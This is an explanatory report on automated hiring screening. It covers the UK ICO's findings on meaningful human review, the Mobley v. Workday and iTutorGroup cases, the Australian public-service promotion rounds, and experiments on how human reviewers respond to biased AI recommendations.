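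A random check can reveal a fault without helping most of the people the fault affects. Suppose, in another invented example, that the software wrongly gives a low score to 500 of 10,000 candidates. A random sample of 200 will include about 10 of them. That should be enough to alert the staff, but the other 490 benefit only if the agency then rescores everyone.

The public service union's deputy secretary, Rebekah Fawcett, told a parliamentary committee in 2024 that Services Australia had ruled out workers with a proven record because they "failed to use language that the algorithm was searching for". The Canberra Times' *Public Sector AI Hiring Practices Under Scrutiny in the Australian Public Service* (2024) links her claim to the 2020 round. The commissioner's findings don't confirm it, because the committees compared people without investigating why the tests had favoured one over another.

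A Services Australia spokesperson replied that delegated staff make all recruitment decisions and that the agency does not use AI-assisted tools to screen résumés or assess video interviews. The spokesperson also said that contractors use some AI-assisted tools to assess applications. Both statements are consistent with the documents, in which software scores the skills assessment and people assess the videos. But if candidates need a good skills score to reach the delegated staff, the staff's authority to decide does little to help candidates who score badly.

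In a union survey the same year, about 137 Services Australia employees, roughly two-thirds of those who had been through a recruitment process involving AI, reported problems with it. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, so the results don't establish how often the tools reject good candidates.

### What UK employers told the regulator

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. In *Recruitment rewired*, published on March 31, 2026, it said that many employers that automate recruitment are likely to be making some decisions without meaningful human involvement.

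The employers mostly used these tools for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate or early-career roles, where applicants have little experience to compare. The software scored CVs, written answers, interview transcripts, psychometric tests and behavioural games. Some tools evaluated the language and tone of video interviews to predict the applicant's personality. The ICO's *Key findings* describe a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles and gives every eligible applicant a personality assessment.

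Most employers thought of their tools as decision support because they generally required hiring managers to review the scores on a dashboard and select candidates for the next stage by hand. But employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO says it frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

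### Green, amber and red

The ICO gives the example of a tool that rates each candidate green, amber or red. The hiring manager can read every candidate's answers and is trained to review all the scores. But she concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, she has rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections, so the law treats these as solely automated decisions even though she clicked the button to reject them.

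Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people apply, 100 of them could do the job well, and the manager recognises a suitable candidate whenever she reads their answers.

| Rating | Applicants | Suitable | Answers the manager reads | Suitable candidates who advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 200 | 60 | All 200 | 60 |
| Amber | 300 | 25 | 60, chosen at random | 5 |
| Red | 500 | 15 | None | 0 |

The manager rejects 140 of the 200 candidates whom the tool recommended, so on the dashboard she would appear to exercise independent judgment. Yet she catches none of the wrong red ratings, and she loses 20 suitable amber candidates. By the ICO's reasoning, her rejections of amber candidates whose answers she never read would probably count as automated too.

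Her behaviour makes sense from the employer's point of view. At four minutes each, reading the red candidates' answers would take her more than 33 hours and find 15 suitable people, when she already has 65. If she has 10 jobs to fill, the employer loses almost nothing by ignoring the red candidates. But the 15 lose the chance to be considered, and this could happen to the same people repeatedly if several employers use a tool that underrates them.

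Employers told the ICO that automation had shortened hiring times, raised candidates' performance in the final stages and improved staff retention. These benefits may be real, but they can't show that the rejections were right, because employers don't know how well the people they rejected would have performed or how long they would have stayed.

Some employers may reject applicants without even a token human review. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

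### The legal test

Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO asks whether a person has real influence over the decision before it is applied, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A manager who has all of these but applies the software's result without considering whether it was appropriate doesn't meet the test.

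The ICO describes a recruiter who uses a tool that ranks candidates by their interview answers. She reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, consults other material such as CVs, and then decides whether each candidate should progress. This counts as meaningful human involvement because she considers everyone, including those at the bottom of the ranking. The test is about how she decides, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that she will spot the tool's mistakes.

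Employers can't satisfy the test by pointing to the psychologists or managers who helped design the scoring. They did that work before anyone applied, so it could not change the outcome for a particular person. Under UK law, by the same reasoning, the Services Australia staff who define a good answer would not count as deciding individual cases, and their later checks could count only for candidates in the sample.

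The ICO makes an exception for "kill questions", simple yes-or-no questions that employers use to filter out people who, for example, don't have the right to work in the UK. It doesn't count the result of a fixed rule as a "decision", because the software doesn't evaluate the candidate. This makes sense for a legal requirement that an employer cannot waive, but it is harder to justify for the other questions the ICO mentions, about qualifications or skills that the employer itself considers necessary. An applicant with an equivalent foreign qualification could answer no and be rejected without the protection that the law gives to people rejected by a score.

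The consequences of failing the test changed on February 5, 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D replaced the old Article 22. The old law largely prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects unless they rested on explicit consent, were necessary for a contract or were authorised by law. According to Mondaq's *Key Provisions Of The Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2026), restrictions of this kind now apply only where the decision uses special category data, such as health or ethnic origin. Employers can otherwise automate a rejection, but they must tell applicants about the automated decision, let them challenge it and offer human intervention.

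So an employer can now either make sure that a person meaningfully considers every candidate at each stage, or accept that software makes the decision and provide the safeguards. Having a person consider everyone removes much of the saving that employers buy these tools for. The ICO acknowledges this tension, which it found most noticeable in rejections. Providing the safeguards is likely to be cheaper, but a person then reviews a rejection only after it is made, and only if the applicant asks.

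Applicants can't sensibly ask for a review if they don't know that software rejected them. Most of the privacy notices the ICO examined were too general to inform candidates properly. Many employers didn't think they were making automated decisions, so they didn't disclose them or put the required safeguards in place. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting recruitment decisions, and the ICO considers these a good basis to build on.

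### How far the UK findings go

The ICO based its findings on voluntary engagement with about 30 employers, not an audit or investigation. It did not name the employers or tools, or publish how many employers fell short. It also did not examine outcomes, so it can't say how many suitable people the tools rejected or whether any group fared worse. Employers that agree to talk to a regulator may be more careful than average, so practice elsewhere could be worse.

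Many of the employers had not fully assessed whether their tools produced biased results, though a few regularly reviewed outcomes for bias and made sure developers had tested the tools for fairness. Some had not completed the required assessment of data protection risks before they began processing applicants' information.

It is also unclear how many employers had broken the law. The ICO gathered all its evidence before February 5, when the stricter rules were still in force, and Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules do not apply retroactively. An employer that unknowingly automated its rejections in 2025 would have needed one of the old exceptions. But the ICO did not initially ask employers which exception they relied on, to avoid confusion while the law was changing.

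By mid-May 2026 the ICO had written to 16 organisations it considered likely to be breaking the rules, and they had committed to acting on its recommendations, according to Tech Times' *ICO Tells UK Employers* (2026). Such letters are milder than the reprimands and fines the regulator can impose.

The ICO consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions from March 31 to May 29. In August, Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* still gave that summer as the expected date for the final version. Since May 12, the ICO has also had a legal duty to prepare a separate code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which is unlikely to take effect before 2027. The code will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed both the guidance and the code as forthcoming.

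## Hiring software lawsuits in the United States

In the United States, much of the public evidence about automated rejections comes from lawsuits, rather than from voluntary disclosures like those UK employers made to the ICO. Rejected applicants describe what they saw from the outside, and the companies deny their claims. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in February 2023, are suing Workday, which makes the hiring software, instead of the employers that rejected them.

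No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The rulings so far have decided only which claims can proceed and what evidence the two sides must hand over.

### A rejection in the middle of the night

Derek Mobley is a black man over 40 with a finance degree, and he says he has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. In June 2021 he complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The EEOC dismissed his complaint in November 2022, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), and he sued three months later.

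Mobley says he applied for one customer service job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. The judge thought this supported an inference that the decision was automated, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). Mobley was also rejected for a job he was already doing as a contractor.

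A rejection sent in the middle of the night, within an hour of submission, is good evidence that nobody read the application. But it doesn't show that an AI score was responsible, because the software may have applied a fixed rule set by the employer, such as a required licence. A slow rejection doesn't prove human review either, since an application can sit unread for a month.

The number of rejections is also weaker evidence than it seems. If every application had a 3% chance of success (an invented figure) and the outcomes were independent, about one applicant in 20 would be rejected 100 times in a row. The judge found the pattern persuasive because the employers were in many industries and had Workday in common. That was enough at this stage, when she had to assume that the alleged facts were true.

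### What the software does

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) discusses two tools. One, Candidate Skills Match, extracts the skills listed in a job posting and in an application, compares them, and gives the employer a rating of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". It can also report that a rating is pending or that it could not score the applicant. Employers can switch the tool off.

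The plaintiffs allege that the other tool, Workday Assessment Connector, can learn that an employer disfavours certain candidates from a protected group and then recommend such candidates less often. Workday told the court that this tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features, but offered no evidence.

The plaintiffs say Workday's AI can score, sort, rank or screen applicants, and sometimes rejects them automatically. They cite Workday's website, which advertised faster hiring by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". (To disposition an application is to record its outcome, which can be a rejection.) Workday's position, as the judge understood it, is that its AI can't reject anyone without some participation by the employer. Even if this is true, auto-adjudication could still occur, because an employer that sets a rule in advance has participated, even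 if nobody reviews the applicants it excludes.

### Does a person decide?

A Workday spokesperson told ITPro, "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring process" (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*). The company says its tools don't make hiring decisions, look only at job qualifications, and were designed around human oversight. Its customers can use its AI features, switch them off or ignore them. On this account, a "low" rating is advice that a recruiter can override.

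The plaintiffs reply that, in many cases, applicants can advance only if they get past the algorithms. A recruiter can hardly override a rating on an application she never opens. The red candidates in the ICO's example had the same problem.

Suppose a recruiter receives 1,000 applications from people over 40 and 1,000 from younger people, and 100 in each group could do the job well. The software rates 60 of the suitable younger applicants "strong", but only 40 of the suitable older ones. The recruiter reads just the "strong" applications, recognises every suitable person among them, and has no age bias at all. She will advance 60 younger applicants and 40 older ones. (The figures are invented.)

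Workday would be right that a person chose who advanced, but that person's fairness did not correct the software's ratings. If she had read all 2,000 applications, she would have advanced 100 people from each group.

Workday has a good argument that employers use its software differently. One may have switched the ratings off, while another's recruiters may read everything. The software could have a large effect at one company and none at another, so a general answer to whether "a person decides" would be wrong for one of them.

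The judge, Rita Lin, didn't need to settle this to let the case continue. She held that the plaintiffs' theory covers software that participates in a decision, not only software that rejects people by itself. So a recruiter's click wouldn't defeat the claim, whereas meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the UK's rules on automated decisions. Human review still matters because the plaintiffs must show that the screening caused the disparate impact, and the ratings can't have caused the rejections if recruiters ignored them.

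### The vendor as the employers' agent

In January 2024, the court dismissed Mobley's original complaint but let him amend it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Workday had argued that it was a software provider, not an employment agency.

Before ruling on the new version, Lin sent the parties some questions. One, quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, was whether anybody would be liable if a vendor knowingly supplied software that screened out everyone who attended a historically black college.

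On July 12, 2024, Judge Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. Federal discrimination laws also cover employers' agents. Employers traditionally decide which applicants to reject and which to interview, and Mobley alleged that they had delegated part of that job to Workday's software. If they had, Workday could be responsible for how the software did it. Lin reasoned that if agents were not liable, companies could escape liability by saying they had handed the function to someone else, or to AI.

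She again rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't alleged that it found jobs for people. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because he offered no specific facts to suggest that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, but she let his disparate impact claims proceed.

Under the ruling, Workday isn't acting as an agent if an employer picks all the criteria and the software merely applies them. Lin compared this to an employer that sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and refuses to interview anyone above a cutoff, in which case the maker of the spreadsheet software wouldn't be to blame. This distinction gives Workday a reason to describe its ratings as a mechanical application of employers' wishes, although its marketing presents them as more intelligent.

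### The age claim goes nationwide

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. By then, four more applicants over 40 had joined Mobley, each reporting that they had submitted hundreds of applications with almost no success.

The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and whom it denied an "employment recommendation". Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's definition, this means that:

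- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received the result, or Workday automatically rejected the applicant.

Workday objected that the collective had no members because Workday doesn't recommend anyone. Judge Lin answered that an applicant with a "low" rating could qualify as a member, and told the parties to work out which ratings count as a refusal to recommend. That left open whether a "good" rating should count, given that "strong" was available.

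The definition doesn't separate applicants whom nobody reviewed from the rest, so the collective could include someone whose "low" rating a recruiter agreed with after reading the whole application. It also doesn't require members to have been qualified for the job. In Lin's view, having to compete on unequal terms is enough of an injury to seek a court order against the practice, though qualifications could affect who gets damages.

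Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its platform during the period. The figure includes applications that people rejected and those sent to employers that had never switched the AI on, so it isn't a count of rejections by AI.

In Michigan, a judge refused to let the *Cahoo* plaintiffs sue for everyone affected, partly because how much employees had contributed varied between fraud findings. Workday's similar argument about how employers used its ratings has failed so far. Lin thought a single body of statistical evidence could show whether the software had a disparate impact on older applicants overall, even if employers gave its ratings different weight. But provisional certification requires little more than plausible allegations, and its main effect is to notify potential members. Once the parties have exchanged evidence, Workday can ask Lin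 to break up the collective.

### The orders of 2026

People had until March 7, 2026 to join the lawsuit, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Wiggins Childs (2026). Applicants deciding whether to join would usually not have known their rating, or whether the employer had used ratings at all.

The day before the deadline, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants, HR Dive reported. She dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs rewrite them. The order attracted a lot of coverage, which puzzled the employment lawyer Heather Bussing. She concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that not much had changed.

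The rewritten claims mostly survived on June 22. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, go through the order claim by claim:

| Claim or theory | Result on June 22, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Discrimination under California law | Continues, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters |
| Jill Hughes's disability claim | Continues, including the allegation that software can treat signs of medical leave as a proxy for illness |
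| FaithLinh Rowe's claim of bias against Asian Americans | Dismissed, because she hadn't asked permission to add it |
| Workday's liability as an employer that uses the tools to hire its own staff | Struck out, because the court hadn't authorised this theory |

Workday had argued that it could be liable under California law only if its customers were. Lin disagreed and held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the hiring process. Plaintiffs may therefore be able to sue a vendor under that law without first proving a case against each employer.

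None of the four results depended on evidence of how the software treated anyone. The June order decided only which claims could stay in the complaint, although ITPro reported it as a go-ahead for a class action.

Workday then asked to immediately appeal the question of whether the age law covers applicants. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on July 6 that Lin refused because an appeal at that point wouldn't advance the case.

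The plaintiffs can no longer count on the EEOC's support. The agency supported Mobley in 2024, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. Private lawsuits like Mobley's can continue and are now more important, although private plaintiffs can't investigate a company before suing the way the EEOC can.

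### One applicant and two birth dates

The EEOC's case against iTutorGroup was much simpler. iTutorGroup refers to three connected companies that hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. EEOC (2022) alleged that the companies programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that the software turned away more than 200 qualified applicants.

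The evidence came from one applicant. According to HR Dive's description of the complaint, iTutorGroup immediately rejected her when she applied with her real birth date, then offered her an interview when she reapplied about a day later with a more recent birth date and otherwise the same information.

This was a good small experiment because she changed only her age. Journalists later tested Rotterdam's welfare model in much the same way, by switching the gender of everyone in the data. A single applicant was enough in her case because the alleged rule was absolute. The law firm Seyfarth points out that the complaint described only a form that asked for birth dates and software that rejected people above certain ages, although the press often called this an AI case. The software it described resembles Lin's spreadsheet, with the employer choosing the cutoff.

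The same test would reveal far less about Workday. A tester could send employers pairs of applications that are identical except for the graduation year. If the younger version got an interview 4% of the time and the older version 2%, she would need to send more than 1,000 of each to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the difference from luck. Even then, she couldn't tell whether the software's rating or the recruiter caused the difference.

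iTutorGroup settled for $365,000. Shared equally among 200 people, that would be about $1,800 each. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023), as the parties first submitted it, the companies deny every allegation and argue that their tutors were independent contractors whom the age law didn't cover. The decree contains no admission and no findings of fact. It describes the alleged cutoffs as "over" 55 and 60, a slight difference from the EEOC's wording, but it also refers to rejected applicants "age 55 and older".

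The judge signed an updated version on September 8, 2023. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* shows that the parties had planned to exchange evidence first on whether the tutors were employees and then on the rejected applicants. They settled before the second part, so the court never examined how the software worked or whether any employee had looked at the rejections.

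The settlement bars the companies from asking applicants for a birth date before making a job offer. If they start hiring American tutors again, they must also contact and interview the applicants they allegedly rejected because of age. They had already stopped hiring in the United States, so these interviews may never happen.

### Intuit, HireVue and Eightfold

In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who worked at Intuit, a financial software company, and had applied for a promotion. The complaint alleges that she had to take a video interview on HireVue's platform, that Intuit refused her request for human captioning, and that the feedback after her rejection advised her to practise active listening. Both companies deny discrimination, and the parties disagree about whether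 software scored the interview. HireVue says Intuit didn't use its AI assessment. If so, a person must have judged her answers, but she had no way to check.

Two job applicants sued another vendor, Eightfold AI, in California in January 2026. They allege that the company compiles reports and scores on applicants, and that employers often discard people with low scores before anyone reads their applications. Eightfold disputes the claims.

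The suit relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that gives people rights over the credit and background reports that companies sell about them. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove that the scores were biased. They argue that applicants should have been told about the reports and given a chance to see and correct them. If they win, rejected applicants could get a copy of the software's report to the employer, which Mobley never had.

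### No reasons, no file and no appeal

A person who loses a benefit usually receives a decision and can appeal it, and the agency keeps a file. Lawyers in Michigan could check such files to see whether an employee or "batch" had completed each step. A rejected job applicant typically gets a short email and may have no way to contest any reason it gives. Hughes says some employers wrongly told her that she didn't meet a minimum requirement.

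A rejected job applicant usually has nobody to appeal to, so there is usually no figure for how often hiring decisions are overturned on appeal. The Australian promotion reviews were an exception because the applicants were already public servants and could appeal.

Lawsuits are supposed to fill this gap by forcing companies to disclose evidence, but *Mobley* shows how hard that can be. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a May 29, 2026 order in which Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on what Workday had to hand over.

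Attorney-client privilege lets Workday keep the data from its bias tests secret, because its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously to make sure they don't harm protected groups, but Judge Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside court didn't waive the privilege. Outsiders therefore can't use the results to check Workday's claim, though the secrecy is no reason to suspect that the results were bad.

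Workday must produce certain records about its own workforce and its compliance as a federal contractor, because it uses the same AI tools as its customers. The records include its EEO-1 reports, annual forms on which large American employers count their staff by sex, race and type of job. These forms don't record age or include rejected applicants, so they provide little evidence on the age claim.

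The most useful evidence would be the customers' data on applicants, which could show whether older people got lower ratings and how often employers rejected people with low ratings. The data might still reveal little about human review, because the ratings and outcomes would be the same whether recruiters read every "low" application before rejecting it or read none. Telling these cases apart would require records of which applications someone had opened, and for how long.

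Workday stores the applicant data, but its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential information without a court order. In 2025, Lin thought the court-order exception would probably let Workday use the data to identify people to notify about the lawsuit. A year later, Beeler found that the exception didn't give Workday the right to obtain the data on demand, so she couldn't require the company to produce it as evidence. The plaintiffs had also subpoenaed other companies for applicant data, and some replied that the plaintiffs should ask Workday.

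## Experiments on people who review biased recommendations

Rejected applicants rarely learn whether a recruiter disagreed with the software, agreed with it or never opened the application. Experiments can distinguish these cases by showing people similar candidates with different recommendations. In two large experiments, biased recommendations shifted people's choices in the direction of the bias. But recruiters on a Danish hiring platform contacted a more even mix of men and women than the software recommended.

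### Shortlisting with a biased assistant

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, collected usable answers from 528 people in the United States, few of whom were professional recruiters. Each did up to four rounds of shortlisting, either for high-status jobs such as sales engineer or for low-status ones such as housekeeper. In each round, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview.

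Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. To make these four about equally qualified, the researchers had asked other people to rate the work histories and kept those with the most similar ratings. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. All five were men, and their names and club memberships indicated their race.

The AI was simulated, so the researchers could choose how biased it was. They set moderate bias to match the bias of three real language models, which had favoured White candidates about three-quarters of the time in a test with similar résumés. With severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. They also tested each level of bias in the opposite direction.

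Anyone who didn't choose the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The table shows estimates from the researchers' statistical model of how often the two were White.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 25% | 23% |
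| Severe bias towards White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 9% | 14% |

Under moderate bias, participants favoured White candidates about as often as the AI did. Some differences between the moderate and unbiased conditions weren't statistically significant, but all the differences between the severe and unbiased conditions were. Everyone started with the round without recommendations, so practice may have had a small effect, but it can't explain why participants' preference reversed when the AI's recommendations did.

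Despite the 90% figure, at least one of the other candidates nearly always got an interview. For high-status jobs, the figures imply that each qualified candidate had about a 75% chance of an interview without AI. When the AI was severely biased towards White candidates, their chance rose to 95% and the other group's fell to 55%.

The four candidates were so similar that a participant could use the recommendation to break a tie without choosing anyone worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would reject a clearly better candidate because software recommended someone else. It also doesn't show whether they would have caught a recommendation of the unqualified candidate, because the AI never made one. The researchers excluded the 15% of original rounds in which participants chose him, so the results describe people who were paying at least some attention.

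Thinking poorly of the AI offered participants limited protection against its bias. For high-status jobs, participants who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates when the AI was severely biased against those candidates than when there was no AI. Hiring experience and familiarity with AI in hiring made no clear difference. These results were exploratory and need a separate test.

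### What the implicit-association test changed

Some participants took an implicit-association test before shortlisting and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories, such as a race and a social status. Employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias.

When participants took the test first, their preferences shifted away from common stereotypes. Their preference for Black candidates for high-status jobs was 13.0% higher, and for Hispanic candidates 12.7% higher. Their preference for Asian candidates for low-status jobs was 12.6% lower.

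Wilson and colleagues suggest that such tests could make people more resilient to biased AI. That reading is optimistic, because none of the separate comparisons was statistically significant. The significant effect was that task order mattered differently for high-status and low-status jobs. This effect wasn't specific to rounds with biased recommendations, so the test may have changed how people judged candidates in general. Participants' test scores didn't predict their choices. The researchers also measured those choices in the same session as the test, so the effect could have faded soon afterward.

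### Professionals who knew about the bias

In the summer of 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

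The applicants were members of the public who had done two tasks a few months earlier. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. They earned more if an applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

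The researchers randomly varied the help they received:

- 460 professionals had no AI.
- 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. They had preregistered a prediction that people would follow the fair AI more often, but it was wrong. With either AI, professionals chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even when the AI rated that applicant two grades higher.

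The generic AI still affected who was successful. Without AI, the professionals had tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. Even a weak influence can matter at scale. If software recommended the man in 10,000 pairs of a man and a woman, and otherwise even-handed reviewers followed it 55% of the time, they would choose 1,000 more men than women. (This example is invented.)

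Before choosing, the professionals had said which characteristics they valued and which type of applicant they preferred. Only 17% called gender irrelevant, and Italians and Germans each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences also influenced their choices, by about the same amount whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. So the fair AI didn't remove people's own biases, but it also didn't help them discriminate more precisely, which the researchers had feared it would.

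Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Their independence from the AI didn't improve their decisions. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the experiment, compares the professionals' results with those they would have achieved by always following the AI.

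| Average result for the chosen applicant | Professionals' choices | Always following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment, no AI | 109.1 | |
| Loan repayment, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Loan repayment, generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Sums completed, no AI | 59.1 | |
| Sums completed, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Sums completed, generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance, and AI didn't help. Like the invented reviewers who cleared flags at random, they often disagreed with the software, but not mainly when it was wrong. The figures in the last column may be too high because the researchers trained the AI on the same applicants and didn't test it on a separate group.

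If those figures are roughly right, the professionals would have earned the most by following the AI that discriminated. An employer could have the same incentive. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants generally put their employer's interests before their own idea of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

### Recruiters at Jobindex

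The best evidence that people can reduce a system's bias comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, software has shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates first, which they can check or ignore. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender.

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. (Kaya works for Jobindex.) They divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the equivalent share of men, so a ratio below 1 means that women were less likely to be contacted. To measure the software alone, they counted its highest-ranked candidates as if recruiters had contacted them all.

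| Candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The software's top recommendations | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who ignored the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the recommendations | 0.854 |
| – chosen from the recommendations | 0.791 |
| – found in a later search | 0.876 |

The combined process had the most balanced result, although women were still about 15% less likely to be contacted. Kaya and Bogers report a statistically significant advantage of 0.063 over recruiters working alone, but the averages they give, 0.854 and 0.813, differ by only 0.041. The 0.063 matches the gap between 0.876 and 0.813, so it may have come from the wrong comparison.

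They also link fairness to deliberation. When recruiters worked alone, the ratio was 0.687 for candidates who appeared on their screens, 0.693 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.813 for those they contacted. Women who appeared on the screen were therefore about 18% more likely to be contacted than men who did.

This fits the idea that careful reading corrects a biased selection, but the study didn't measure or vary how long recruiters spent on each CV. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity. That would have been difficult with gender hidden, though a CV can contain clues to it. Or perhaps the searches returned weak matches that were disproportionately male, and recruiters rejected them after a closer look.

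It is less clear that checking the recommendations made recruiters fairer. They decided for each vacancy whether to check the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill, so the two groups of vacancies differed. The software's own ratio was 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters checked its list and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies about 0.68 where they didn't check it. So the vacancies with a checked list had an advantage of roughly 0.03 before recruiters did anything, which could explain much of the 0.041.

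The ratio is also a rough measure of fairness because it compares all women in the database with all men, not just those qualified for a particular vacancy. Jobindex doesn't know whom employers eventually hired, but it didn't get fewer positive responses from the people it contacted when the list was more balanced.

But the recruiters clearly improved on the software. Even the people they chose from its recommendations were more balanced as a group than its top candidates. They were slightly less balanced than those chosen by recruiters who ignored the recommendations, which suggests that the software may still have influenced the result.

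### Why the results differ

The American participants could choose only from the five people they were shown, while Jobindex recruiters could search the whole database. The candidates the recruiters found there did the most to make the combined list more balanced. A recruiter could still find a suitable woman whom the software had ranked too low, but a hiring manager who sees only the candidates with the highest scores can't.

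Forming an opinion before seeing the recommendation might help reviewers, but none of the three studies tested this properly. Jobindex always showed its list first, so no group searched before seeing it. The European professionals had to state their preferences before they saw any recommendations, and they followed the recommendations far less than the American participants did. But the tasks differed in too many other ways to attribute this to the order. The European applicants differed in age, income and education, so participants had other reasons to choose between them, whereas the American candidates were almost interchangeable.

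Time could also matter. The Americans had about a minute for each qualified candidate. Jobindex recruiters saw about 106 CVs for an average vacancy and opened 24. Jobindex tells them to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods. Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the balance varied from month to month, but they didn't compare the figures with recruiters' workloads.

Good software may also make people less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. He called this "falling asleep at the wheel".

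The European experiment is evidence against relying on a general warning about bias. It may help more if reviewers notice the bias themselves. According to Wilson and colleagues, a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach on bias for or against immigrants found that people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias. In Wilson and colleagues' own experiment, participants who considered the AI unimportant changed their choices by an average of only 4% when its severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when the bias went against stereotypes. They may have recognised only the familiar kind of discrimination.

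A reviewer may be unable to notice bias in a single case, because a recommendation to reject one woman looks the same whether the software is biased or she is unsuitable. The bias becomes visible only across many candidates.

### Recruiters' sense of control

Recruiters also can't easily resist software's influence if they don't realise where it has shaped their decisions. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 people in the United States who had recently used generative AI in hiring. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but AI was helping to define job requirements, write the criteria for judging interviews and summarise what candidates had said.

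Suppose an AI summary of an interview leaves out a candidate's two years of managing a team. A recruiter who relied on the summary could disagree with every score and still reject him for lack of management experience. In the experiments, by contrast, the recommendation was clearly labelled and participants could compare it with the candidates' details.

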